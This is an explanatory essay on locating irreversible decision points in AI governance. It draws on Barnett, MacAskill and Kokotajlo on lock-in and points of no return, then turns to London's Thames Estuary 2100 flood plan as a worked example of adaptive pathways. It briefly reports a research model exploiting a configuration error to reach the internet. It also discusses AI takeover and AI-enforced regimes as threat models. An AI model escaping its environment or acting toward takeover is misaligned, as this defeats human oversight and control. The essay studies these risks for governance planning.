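# Identifying irreversible decision points for AI governance when their timing is uncertain

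## What makes a decision point irreversible, and why its date is uncertain

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and international agreements through which people steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most governance choices can be revised later, as when a legislature amends a reporting rule or a company rewrites its safety policy, but a few cannot. A decision point is a moment when someone must make a choice to keep a given set of options open. It is irreversible if, once those options are lost, nobody can restore them or nobody will. The most serious irreversible choices would produce lock-in, a sharp and lasting fall in the range of long-run outcomes that remain likely, but smaller choices can be irreversible in the same way.

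Publishing a model's weights, the numbers in which a trained model stores what it has learned, is an irreversible decision. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that publishing them lets other people reuse, modify and adapt the model. Once other people have copies, the developer cannot get them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such releases irreversible, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after release, the remaining remedies are measures taken outside the model. A pause in training, by contrast, leaves the developer free to decide later whether to continue. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI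 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026).

Continuing AI development is harder to undo than pausing it, even if nobody publishes anything. Ordinary training spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves checkpoints. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that nobody yet knows how to prove to an outsider that every copy has been deleted.

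### Kinds of irreversibility

Some developments are impossible to reverse, or so nearly impossible that a planner should treat them as irreversible. Barnett lists 15 developments that would weaken a government's ability to restrain AI and grades each by how hard it would be to undo. Five get the grade "almost impossible": continued progress in training methods, new technical paradigms, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of models that can run without human help. All five consist of information. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and destroying one copy leaves the others intact.

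Other reversals are possible but too burdensome. Barnett grades six of his developments "difficult", among them the spread of AI chips into places where governments cannot track them and a society's growing dependence on AI systems. A government could in principle find the chips, just as a country could rebuild its cities around something other than the car. The car was the favourite example of David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) summarises his view that developed technologies become entrenched because they depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Collingridge called the burden of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost". How high a control cost is too high depends on who bears it and how frightened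 they are, so the threshold can change after an accident.

Some reversals are affordable and technically simple, but nobody with the power to order them wants them. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, describes a case in which weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing things down. Competition can have a similar effect. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, report Collingridge's view that rivalry between firms or nations narrows the range of options and dulls the critical judgement of influential people, who compete over a single path and stop looking for others.

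Barnett grades four of his 15 developments as "reversible", and three of the four are political: the influence of AI companies, the refusal of states to accept international verification, and the lack of credible enforcement. Leaders can change their minds about all three, though predictions about whether they will do so have been wrong before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mutual distrust. It would be a mistake to treat a politically unwelcome reversal as no more feasible than recalling published weights, or to count on it happening.

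Options can close without anybody choosing to close them. Tracking the world's AI chips is feasible at present because a few large data centres hold the vast majority of them, weighted by performance. Barnett expects the absolute number of scattered chips to grow unless governments intervene, so the option of tracking could disappear if they simply wait. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the same point more cautiously, warning that the opportunity to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely". Doing nothing is therefore a choice with its own consequences, and a planner who treats it as the safe default is assuming something about how fast the alternatives are disappearing.

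### The closing date and the lead time

The decision point, the date by which someone has to act to prevent a bad outcome, may come years before the outcome itself. Suppose a government wants to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model on hidden chips. The outcome is the training of that model. The closing date, after which an option can no longer take effect, comes earlier, when so many chips have scattered that a tracking scheme would miss too many of them. The decision point comes earlier still, because officials need time to write the rules and manufacturers need time to build location-tracking into a new generation of chips.

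Kokotajlo's essay is about the gap between the first two dates. He argued that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, after which a given actor can no longer significantly change the outcome. He thought it might come years before any of the usual milestones of advanced AI, and he allowed that an actor might lose influence gradually over several years rather than on a single date.

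The gap between the closing date and the decision point is the lead time, meaning the time between deciding on a measure and its taking effect. The rule is subtraction:

latest decision date = closing date − lead time

If an option closes at the start of 2030 and the measure takes three years, the decision has to be made by the start of 2027. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, says that oversight similarly requires information to arrive early enough for an intervention to change the course of events. Even an accurate warning is of no use for the three-year measure if it comes after the start of 2027.

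In practice nobody knows the closing date. What a planner may have is a spread of possible dates with probabilities attached, and then the rule needs one more ingredient, the risk of being too late that the planner is willing to accept. Write T for the unknown closing date, L for the lead time and r for the accepted risk. Waiting until date t is acceptable as long as

P(T < t + L) ≤ r

or, in words, as long as the chance that less than the lead time remains is still within the accepted risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the option closes before 2029, and the lead time is two years. A planner who accepts a 10% risk must decide by the start of 2027.

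The deadline for deciding depends on the early edge of the forecast and hardly at all on the middle. Suppose the same forecast gives even odds that the option closes before 2035. A planner who works from that date will conclude that the decision can wait until the start of 2033, six years after the cautious planner's deadline, and has an even chance of being too late. The lead time matters just as much. If the measure takes three years instead of two, the cautious planner's deadline was the start of 2026.

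The accepted risk should depend on both the benefits of waiting and the loss from missing the deadline. Waiting allows more evidence to arrive, and the measure may prove unnecessary (economists call the gain from keeping a choice open option value). Waiting another year makes sense if these benefits outweigh the added chance of missing the deadline multiplied by what the planner would lose by missing it. A measure that imposes little burden and protects something very valuable therefore justifies a low accepted risk and an early decision. Barnett reasons this way when he recommends that governments track chips and require developers to report dangerous capabilities now. These steps do not halt anything, and he judges their burden today to be relatively small. The comparison is harder for a more burdensome measure, such as a halt to development.

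A planner who reaches 2027 and finds the option still open can rule out the earliest closing dates in the forecast, and a fresh calculation may allow a little more time. But this works only if the planner can tell that the option is still open, and Barnett doubts that anyone can. Nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much, or how to measure whether a system is capable enough to set off dangerous development by itself. He thinks people may recognise such a threshold only after crossing it.

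### Deep uncertainty and the Collingridge dilemma

The calculation above assumed that somebody could supply the figure of 10%. Often nobody can, or two competent people supply very different figures. Analysts call this deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the important variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. The idea goes back to another RAND work, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003).

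Estimates of progress in training methods give a sense of the scale of the problem. Each year developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, and the estimates that Barnett collects put the annual reduction anywhere between a factor of 3 and a factor of 60. Consider a model that takes 10,000 specialised chips to train, and ask when ten chips will be enough for the same job in the same time. That is a thousandfold reduction. At a factor of 3 a year it takes a little over six years; at a factor of 60 it takes about 20 months. Now suppose that a government wants monitoring in place before ten chips are enough, and that the monitoring takes two years to set up. On the slow estimate it has more than four years to make up its mind. On the fast one it is already four months late. (Regulators could respond by watching smaller clusters as they go, so the option would erode by degrees,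 but each step makes the monitoring more intrusive.)

Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice built on predictions can, in such conditions, undermine trust and hinder good decisions. One reason is that opponents of a policy can attack the forecast instead of the policy. The subtraction rule still applies in a weaker form, since a planner can work out the latest decision date separately under each serious view. If that date is ten years away under every view, resolving the disagreement can wait. If the dates fall on both sides of today, as in the chip example, the planner has to either act on the earliest credible date or find a plan that does not depend on settling the disagreement. One such plan is an adaptive pathway, a planned sequence of measures in which later steps depend on observed conditions.

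Collingridge thought the difficulty was built into technology in general. The Collingridge dilemma is that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but they do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow". In 1908 a government could easily have reshaped the motor car, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or leaded petrol. The harms are now well known but hard to remove.

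Collingridge proposed that people stop trying to predict and instead prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover and repair mistakes quickly and cheaply. Croy objects that this still requires prediction, because ease of correction costs money, and someone who cannot foresee air pollution cannot estimate the cost of monitoring it. Trying to "keep options open" in general doesn't help either, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and people need a forecast to tell which ones are worth keeping. Croy thinks that knowledge comes in degrees. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908, and people can make reasonable judgements when they have neither full ignorance nor hindsight.

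Croy seems right that nobody can decide how much to give up for flexibility without some idea of the harm. But Collingridge observed that one can often judge how hard a decision would be to correct by looking at the decision itself, and this applies well to AI. For example, a developer can know that published weights will stay published without knowing how people will use them.

The same tension runs through the debate on when to regulate AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, and is willing to defer some risks until more is known about the relevant capabilities. But it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the potential harms are severe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that waiting for "enough" evidence could itself impair the ability to act. It proposes starting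 with rules about process, which help people identify and study risks before anyone decides on substantive rules. This is a sensible response to the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, but it helps less with the late half, because a government can understand a risk well and still lack a measure that would take effect in time.

### Four questions for locating a decision point

A claim that a decision point is irreversible has to specify which option closes, such as recalling a model or tracking chips, and how it closes, because a decision that is impossible to reverse calls for more caution than one that would be unpopular to reverse.

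If nobody can predict the date of a decision point, that date has to be linked to something people can observe, such as a test result, an amount of computation, or an incident. The observation has to come before the last date on which the decision can be made, and it has to track what matters closely enough to be worth acting on.

The lead time for a response covers every step from the decision to its effect, including the slow legal and diplomatic ones. If people need three months to notice and confirm the observation, those months also reduce the time available.

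*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that starts from Collingridge's dilemma, divides the capability to intervene into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. An actor can have three of these and lack the fourth. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives an American example. Executive Order 14,409, signed in 2026, recognises the risks of frontier AI and of AI agents but does not specify who may order a deployment halted. One actor can also lose the ability to intervene while another still has it. A company that has published its model's weights can no longer withdraw them, but a government may still be able to restrict the large computing clusters that would be used to train the model's successor.

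## Predicting lock-in: MacAskill's and Kokotajlo's analyses of advanced AI

Hinge-point analysis looks for decision points by identifying future events that would sharply narrow the range of long-run outcomes, then working back from each event to the choices that shape it. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, does this for advanced AI in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described two ways of finding such events. One is to model the decade after AI matches people at some crucial tasks. The other is to picture a future that one would be glad to reach and ask how the world could fail to reach it.

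Much of MacAskill's analysis depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match skilled people across a wide range of mental work. He thinks AGI could set off an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, and that decades of technological change could follow within a few years. People would then have to make decisions within a short time that would otherwise have been spread over generations.

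### When a feature of the world locks in

MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. *AGI and Lock-in* applies the same test to values. Global value lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors might have adopted many different values before then, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it.

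Lock-in can happen even while institutions keep changing. Forethought's essay gives the example of either the United States or China becoming dominant after the creation of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The winner's system of government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but the result of the contest could still shape everything that came later. Lock-in can also happen when escape is possible, because a ruler may be able to change course but never want to. MacAskill regards such cases as central. A planner therefore can't rule out lock-in just because somebody could still undo the decision.

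The definition is somewhat vague, because nobody has specified how much uncertainty counts as "notable", and MacAskill accepts that no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker lasting effects. The uncertainty is also the forecasters' own, so it can fall because they learn a fact that was true all along, when nobody had a choice to make. MacAskill deals with this by looking for events that could easily have gone another way, that would have effects for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change the expected value of the future.

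### An AI-enforced constitution

The mechanism that MacAskill sets out in most detail also comes from *AGI and Lock-in*. Suppose that one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could proceed as follows:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country directly. Alternatively, all military and police robots might obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI and watch for anyone building robots with other loyalties.
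3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the enforcing systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they have kept their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and successors reinterpret the rules. Stored weights can outlast any founder, and they are easy to copy. That makes a published model hard to recall, and in this case it would preserve a regime.

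Before step 1, people can argue about what the constitution says and whether it includes a procedure for amendment. Before step 2, they can refuse to hand over the army, or insist that military AI systems answer to more than one authority. After step 2, the robots would prevent any such change. The last decision point therefore comes no later than step 2, perhaps long before anyone could tell whether the constitution would endure.

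Steps 1 and 4 are less secure than they look. Step 1 assumes that developers can reliably give an AGI the goal they intend. If they cannot, the world might lock in a goal that nobody chose. In step 4, the original AGI knows nothing that happened after its storage, so something has to inform it of new circumstances, and that may well be the systems under inspection. Perfect fidelity over a thousand years therefore seems doubtful. But lock-in requires only that the range of likely outcomes becomes much narrower, and an imperfect version of this process could achieve that.

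Lock-in could also happen without world domination. A single country could follow the same steps within its borders and keep the result as long as it maintained its share of world power. Two countries could bind each other with an AI-enforced treaty if each could verify the loyalties of the other's military and police systems. That would take a much better understanding of model weights than anyone has now. MacAskill thinks both sides might want some such treaties because they could prevent a war, so a planner who finds a possible lock-in still has to decide whether to avoid it.

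### Other ways to make power last

Death has always limited how long one person can impose their values. In MacAskill's example, if Stalin had been able to upload his mind or train an AGI that closely imitated him, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

Even rulers who die could choose their successors' values, because most future minds will probably be AI systems, and developers will design their preferences. MacAskill points out that a dictator whose population was designed to be loyal would not need surveillance. Designing preferences could also stop moral progress in a democracy, if each generation gave the next its own opinions. People might also learn to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A zealot could choose never to doubt again, and someone who chose to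 want to obey a certain teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would resist changing it later.

All of this would last only if nothing upset it from outside. In the past, inventions, disasters, mistakes and foreign rivals have overturned most regimes. Forethought's essay suggests that each of these threats could fade. Inventions would stop once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything there was to discover, and advanced AI would help leaders foresee disasters and avoid mistakes. Rivals would disappear if one group dominated the world, and would stop mattering if defence became much easier than attack, which MacAskill thinks may be the case between star systems. Whoever first held a star system could then keep it, so the rule for allocating them, whether by auction or first come, first served, would fix the distribution of power indefinitely. He estimates that sending small spacecraft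 to every star system in the galaxy would take as much energy as the Sun produces in minutes or hours.

A reader commenting on a summary of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI-run institutions had conflicting values. They might fight until one destroyed the others, and natural selection would then go on much as before. The essay's argument therefore depends heavily on rivals disappearing or being unable to conquer one another. Otherwise, even a state whose constitution AI enforced perfectly could fall to a stronger neighbour.

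Entrenchment can begin before any of these technologies exist. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for leaders who can very probably hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use the 20 to secure 40. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each term, however long it is. Their chance of surviving ten terms is then 0.9^10, or about 35%. Ten terms of ten years each add up to a century, but if each term is twice as long as the one before, they add up to 10,230 years. No past ruler has kept doubling their terms in this way, so the new technologies would have to arrive before the early terms ran out.

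### How much of the future this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If V is the value of the future, its variance today splits into two parts:

Var(V) = Var(E[V | this century's events]) + E[Var(V | this century's events)]

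The first part is what this century's events account for, and the second is what remains on average after them. Suppose somebody scores possible futures from 0 to 100, and their forecast has a variance of 300. If this century's events will move their best estimate up or down by 10 points, those events account for 100 of the variance and leave 200, a fall of one third. The standard deviation, which is measured in points, falls only from about 17 to 14. On MacAskill's figure, most of the uncertainty would remain after this century, even though the stakes of its events would be very large.

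He bases the estimate on a chain of judgements and shows no calculation. When he wrote, forecasts on Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks it more likely than not that explosive growth would follow AGI. He expects that in an intelligence explosion even a small lead would become decisive, and that the winner would protect its position. Leaders would have good reasons to introduce at least temporary controls against new weapons, and the prospect of living indefinitely would give them a selfish reason to keep those controls.

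MacAskill relies on history to support the claim that people would try to entrench themselves. One of his examples is Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 people. The sect had disappeared by 1350. Such examples are good evidence that rulers try to entrench themselves, but much weaker evidence that anyone could make the result permanent. MacAskill says he is not confident that the events he describes will occur. The figure of one third is best read as a statement of how seriously he takes them.

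### Problems that can wait for better AI

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see little to decide now, because the other problems no longer matter if superintelligence turns against people, and it can solve them if it does what people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, extra work finding drug candidates by hand will soon make little difference, and any drug missed this year can still be found later.

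Some problems arise before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and a later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than an AI takeover, since a takeover is surely easier for AI systems with powerful human helpers.

Other problems have long lead times. Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians and chief executives serve terms of several years, and people need time to learn a subject. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. At that pace, fifty years' worth of technological change would happen during a five-year treaty negotiation. In terms of the subtraction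 rule, faster technology brings closing dates nearer while many lead times stay the same.

An option can also close because people learn something, even though information is normally the main benefit of waiting. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. Similarly, before it becomes clear which small group might take over a country's government, nearly everyone there can agree that none should.

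MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest changing the order of events. Governments could agree that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave time to consult better AI about how to share out the stars. Or they could get AI help sooner, for instance by removing procurement rules that would keep officials from using advanced AI at a critical moment.

### The point of no return

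Kokotajlo used the same backward reasoning to define his point of no return, applying it to one outcome, an AI takeover, and to one group, the people trying to prevent it. In one of his examples, a superhuman AGI is still isolated from the outside world. Nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals people intend), rivals will soon build their own, and there isn't enough time to persuade them of the danger. The point of no return has already passed, even though the AI systems might take years to conquer the world.

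In his second example, the economy has become too dependent on profitable AI for anyone to slow it down. He adds that people would then wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that governments and AI companies will not take the risks seriously. A forecast of when AI will match human ability would give no warning of this case.

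The date of a point of no return depends on who is acting and by what means. A tanker that needs two miles to stop passes its point of no return two miles from the reef, while a small boat on the same course passes it much later. In Kokotajlo's first example, safety researchers who can only persuade are already too late, but a government that could shut down the rival laboratories within a week might not be. Preparing a faster measure moves the date, so nobody can calculate the date first and then use it to choose the measures. Kokotajlo's definition does refer to a particular group, and he measures the loss against the group's current influence, even if it had more in the past. This objection therefore applies mainly to people who speak of *the* point of no return as if it were the same for everyone.

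In the economic and persuasion examples, political will could also return. An accident or an election might revive support for restrictions that looked hopeless a year earlier. The loss of will is final only if something prevents it from recovering in time. A physical option might close first. For example, if chips scatter in 2030, renewed public demand for chip tracking in 2031 will achieve little. The loss might also sustain itself, as it would if persuasion tools kept defeating every attempt to restore sensible debate. A planner who cannot identify an obstacle of this kind is guessing about public opinion when they call a political loss irreversible.

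### Reasons to doubt that the decisive time is now

People have often believed that they lived at a decisive moment. Li Si, a philosopher in Qin-era China, told his ruler that the chance to unify the world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill once argued against making this kind of claim about the present. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he measured a time's influence by the expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. He then asked how likely it was that people alive today are among the million most influential people who will ever live.

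If a trillion trillion people are still to come, and each person should reason as a random member of the whole population, the starting probability of living at the hinge of history is one in a million trillion. With a hundred trillion still to come, it is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about 10 million, whereas a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance favours its claim by a factor of about 3. MacAskill compared this to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order, where the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled the pack. Anyone who seems to be living at the hinge of history should likewise suspect a mistake in the reasoning.

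He also argued from past trends that our descendants may know better than we do. An educated European in 1600, for example, who believed in witches and saw nothing wrong with slavery, would have done more good by passing money on to the present than by spending it. He conceded that today's economic growth is highly unusual and that critical inventions are more likely to come in periods of rapid change. But he thought this was a reason to single out the next few thousand years, and gave little reason to single out our own lifetimes.

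Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that this calculation assumes that humanity survives to fill the galaxy. Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose phrase MacAskill was examining, had called the present decisive because humanity might not survive. If N is the number of people to come, in millions, the starting probability is the average of 1/N across the possible futures, which can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average N. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the probability is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000. That is 13 orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's smallest figure, though raising it to one in ten would still take evidence that multiplies the odds by a factor in the thousands.

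Mogensen also found the argument from past trends unclear, because it depends on a distinction between spending and investing that MacAskill never fully defines. For instance, recruiting altruists counts as investing, while changing people's values by other means seems to count as spending. And if both spending and investing become more effective over time, a rising trend in one is not enough to decide between them.

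MacAskill has since partly changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours that, in his informal comparison, arguments from how things work in detail had led to better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and AI progress than arguments from base rates. He wished he had kept a more formal record, and he acknowledged that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, do not share many of his present views. The successes he cited concern trends over a few years. They are a reason to take rapid AI progress seriously, but much weaker evidence about whether its results would last for millennia.

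A planner can act without settling this debate. An option may be worth protecting even if greater opportunities come in a later century, and a government that wants to track AI chips only needs to know when tracking will stop working. MacAskill's old warning applies more directly to anyone who calls for drastic measures on the grounds that the whole future depends on the next few years.

### An order of events, with few dates

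Hinge-point analysis is better at ordering events than at dating them. A human seizure of power with the help of AI probably comes before a takeover by AI alone. A bargain to share power has to be made before the parties know who will win, and rules for dividing up the stars have to be set before anyone can launch probes to them. These claims could be right whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2060.

One of the closing opportunities that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss has a near date. They expect governments to reach major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and they note that the last significant one stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. That date comes from the plans of United Nations diplomats, not from a forecast of AI. For most of the other choices, a planner has to replace the date with a condition, such as robots making up most of a country's army, and find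 a way to notice early enough to act before the condition is met.

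## The Thames Estuary 2100 plan: adaptive pathways in use

Flood planners have long tied decisions to conditions rather than to dates they could not predict. Their best-known method is Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues set out in 2013. The planner decides what a defence has to achieve, finds the conditions under which each possible measure would stop achieving it, and uses scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive. The planner then maps the possible sequences of measures and chooses what to monitor, so that work on each new measure starts before the old one fails.

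London's tidal flood defences are a useful test of this approach because officials have published their original dates and their reasons for changing them. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan predates the 2013 method but follows the same logic.

### What the walls and the barrier do

London is most at risk from the sea during a storm tide, when a storm in the North Sea coincides with a high tide. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, protects the city from storm tides. The river walls upstream, towards central London, are only high enough for ordinary high tides, so the Environment Agency closes the gates when forecasters expect a tide to overtop the walls. The barrier does not protect the land downstream, so the walls there have to withstand storm tides. The agency's *Thames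 Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring review of the plan's first ten years, put the number of people in the area at 1.42 million and the value of their homes at £321 billion.

### When each defence stops being enough

The barrier has to protect central London against a storm tide that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. Planners use the term "adaptation tipping point" for the condition under which a current measure stops meeting its objective. The barrier reaches one when the sea has risen too far for it to provide this level of protection, which the agency expects to happen around 2070.

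The tipping point for the upstream walls is less obvious. If the sea rises and nobody raises the walls, the agency can still keep London dry by closing the barrier more often. But frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, make the barrier less reliable, and delay shipping. The agency has therefore set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. The walls are too low once preventing floods would take more closures than that, even if water has never come over them. Raising the walls lets higher tides pass upriver safely, so the barrier can stay open more often.

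Closures can increase much faster than the sea rises. There are about 700 high tides a year, and most peak well below the level at which the agency closes the gates. As the sea rises, ordinary high tides get closer to that level, and each extra centimetre brings more tides over it than the last.

Planners use scenarios to estimate when these conditions will be met. Suppose a wall will be too low once the sea has risen by another 30 cm. Between 1990 and 2018 the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by about 3.6 mm a year relative to the land. The wall would last another 83 years at that rate, but only 30 at 10 mm a year. Engineers can design its replacement without knowing which rate is right, because the height they need is the same either way.

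The Environment Agency uses the same reasoning for the whole estuary. *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the required height of each defence will stay the same even if the deadline for reaching it moves. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can therefore still agree on what to build. This works because a rising sea passes through the same heights in the same order under every scenario.

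### Seven ways forward from the present barrier

The agency is considering seven options for the barrier's future. It could upgrade the barrier, with or without four flood storage areas on marshes. It could build a new barrier downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. The other three options involve a second set of gates, with locks for boats, at either of the new sites or at the present one.

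Double gates would cost more, and the agency says it cannot justify them on current projections. But it expects London to need them by 2120 whichever option it chooses now. By then, raising the walls a third time would change the riverside too much, so the barrier would have to keep out many ordinary high tides as well as storm tides, and eventually it might have to close on every high tide.

A map of pathways helps planners find dead ends, which are measures that would leave no workable next step. None of the seven options appears to be a dead end, because engineers could add a second set of gates at any of the three sites. Choosing the wrong option could waste billions of pounds, but planners would still have a way to protect the city in the 22nd century.

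London could lose an option less noticeably if somebody builds on the land that option requires. Part of a tidal barrier stands on the river bank, and demand for land along the estuary is very high. The agency wants to secure the land for a new barrier by 2050 and has published maps of two areas of interest, one of 4 square kilometres and the other of 7. Until it chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option. Keeping several sites available burdens landowners and councils, and most of those sites will turn out to be unnecessary, but it preserves option value, because a new housing estate could otherwise rule out a barrier before anyone had decided against it.

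### What the agency watches

In pathway planning, a signal is an observation showing that a decision is approaching, and a trigger is one showing that the decision must be made now. Because of the lead time, the trigger for replacing the barrier has to come while the old one still works. The agency therefore cannot wait for the barrier to fail, and has to act on a forecast or an earlier measurement that reliably predicts the failure.

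It monitors ten indicators:

1. sea level
2. extreme water levels
3. river flows
4. the condition of the defences
5. the operation of the barrier
6. people, property, infrastructure and policy
7. erosion and deposition
8. habitat
9. social, cultural and commercial value
10. public and institutional attitudes to flood risk

The Environment Agency reviews these every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. After a review, the agency can move a deadline, revise a recommendation or switch to a different pathway.

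Some indicators were much more informative than others in the first decade. Tide gauges showed that the sea at Southend had risen by about 15 cm between 1911 and 2018, and that the rise had accelerated. River flows were harder to interpret. Of those analysed, 93% had increased over 30 years, but the agency could not tell whether this was a lasting trend or natural variation. The agency had to cancel its survey of public attitudes because of the pandemic.

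The share of defences in adequate condition had fallen from 98.6% at the five-year review to 97.5%, just below the agency's target of 98%. The drop was small, but it was consistent with national research showing that flood defences were deteriorating faster than engineers had thought. Planners would have missed this deterioration if they had monitored only the sea.

The number of barrier closures varies too much from year to year to be a good trigger for raising the upstream walls, even though the limit itself is a number of closures. From mid-2013 to mid-2014 the agency closed the barrier 50 times, exactly the limit, but it did not have to raise the walls at once because the limit applies to the average. Most of those closures were also against river flooding after exceptionally heavy rain, rather than against tides. Carbon Brief counted 43 closures by 18 February 2014, 38 against river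 flooding and five against tides.

In the decades up to mid-2020, only two other years had more than ten closures, and the agency found no statistically significant increase. It expects an increase to become easier to detect as sea level rise accelerates. But waiting for a statistically significant trend would use up time needed for construction, so the agency has to rely on a model of future closures, even though it has almost 40 years of records.

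### Why the dates moved in 2023

The Environment Agency completed its first full revision of the plan in April 2023. The main changes appear in its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and in its current list of deadlines.

| Step | 2012 plan | After the 2023 revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| Decide on the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
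| Raise the upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the chosen barrier option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

The 2021 review found that the sea was rising at about the rate projected for the original plan. The date for raising the walls moved earlier because the Environment Agency changed what it expected to happen next and how it calculated the consequences. The BBC's *Thames flood defences must be raised sooner, says Environment Agency* linked the earlier date to rising seas, which is true but leaves out these changes.

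The Environment Agency adopted a higher projection of sea level rise after new national climate projections came out in 2018. Under official guidance, planners were to concentrate on the highest scenario, in which the sea at Southend rises by 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. The agency noted that the observed rise was comparable to this scenario, but warned against assuming that the match would continue. The match is weak evidence for the scenario, because most of the projected rise is still to come. At 3.6 mm a year, the sea rose by about 10 cm between 1990 and 2018. To reach 1.15 metres by 2100, it would have to rise by an average of almost 13 mm a year from then on, more than three times as fast.

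The agency also raised the baseline from which it measures future rises, because better data showed that the large tides around each new and full moon were higher than it had thought. Suppose a wall can cope with tides 30 cm above the baseline, but the true baseline is 5 cm higher than planners thought. The wall can then cope with a rise of only 25 cm. If the sea rises by 10 mm a year, as forecast, the wall becomes too low five years earlier than expected.

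A better model of closures also made a difference. In 2021 and 2022 the agency worked with Ivan Haigh of the University of Southampton on a tool that simulates many possible futures and counts the closures in each. It accounts for sea level, storm surges, river flows and forecast accuracy, as well as natural cycles that make high tides higher in some years than others. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, attribute the move from 2065 to 2050 both to updated climate data and to the expected effect of the peaks in these cycles. A smooth projection of sea level rise would miss those peaks, when the barrier has to close most often.

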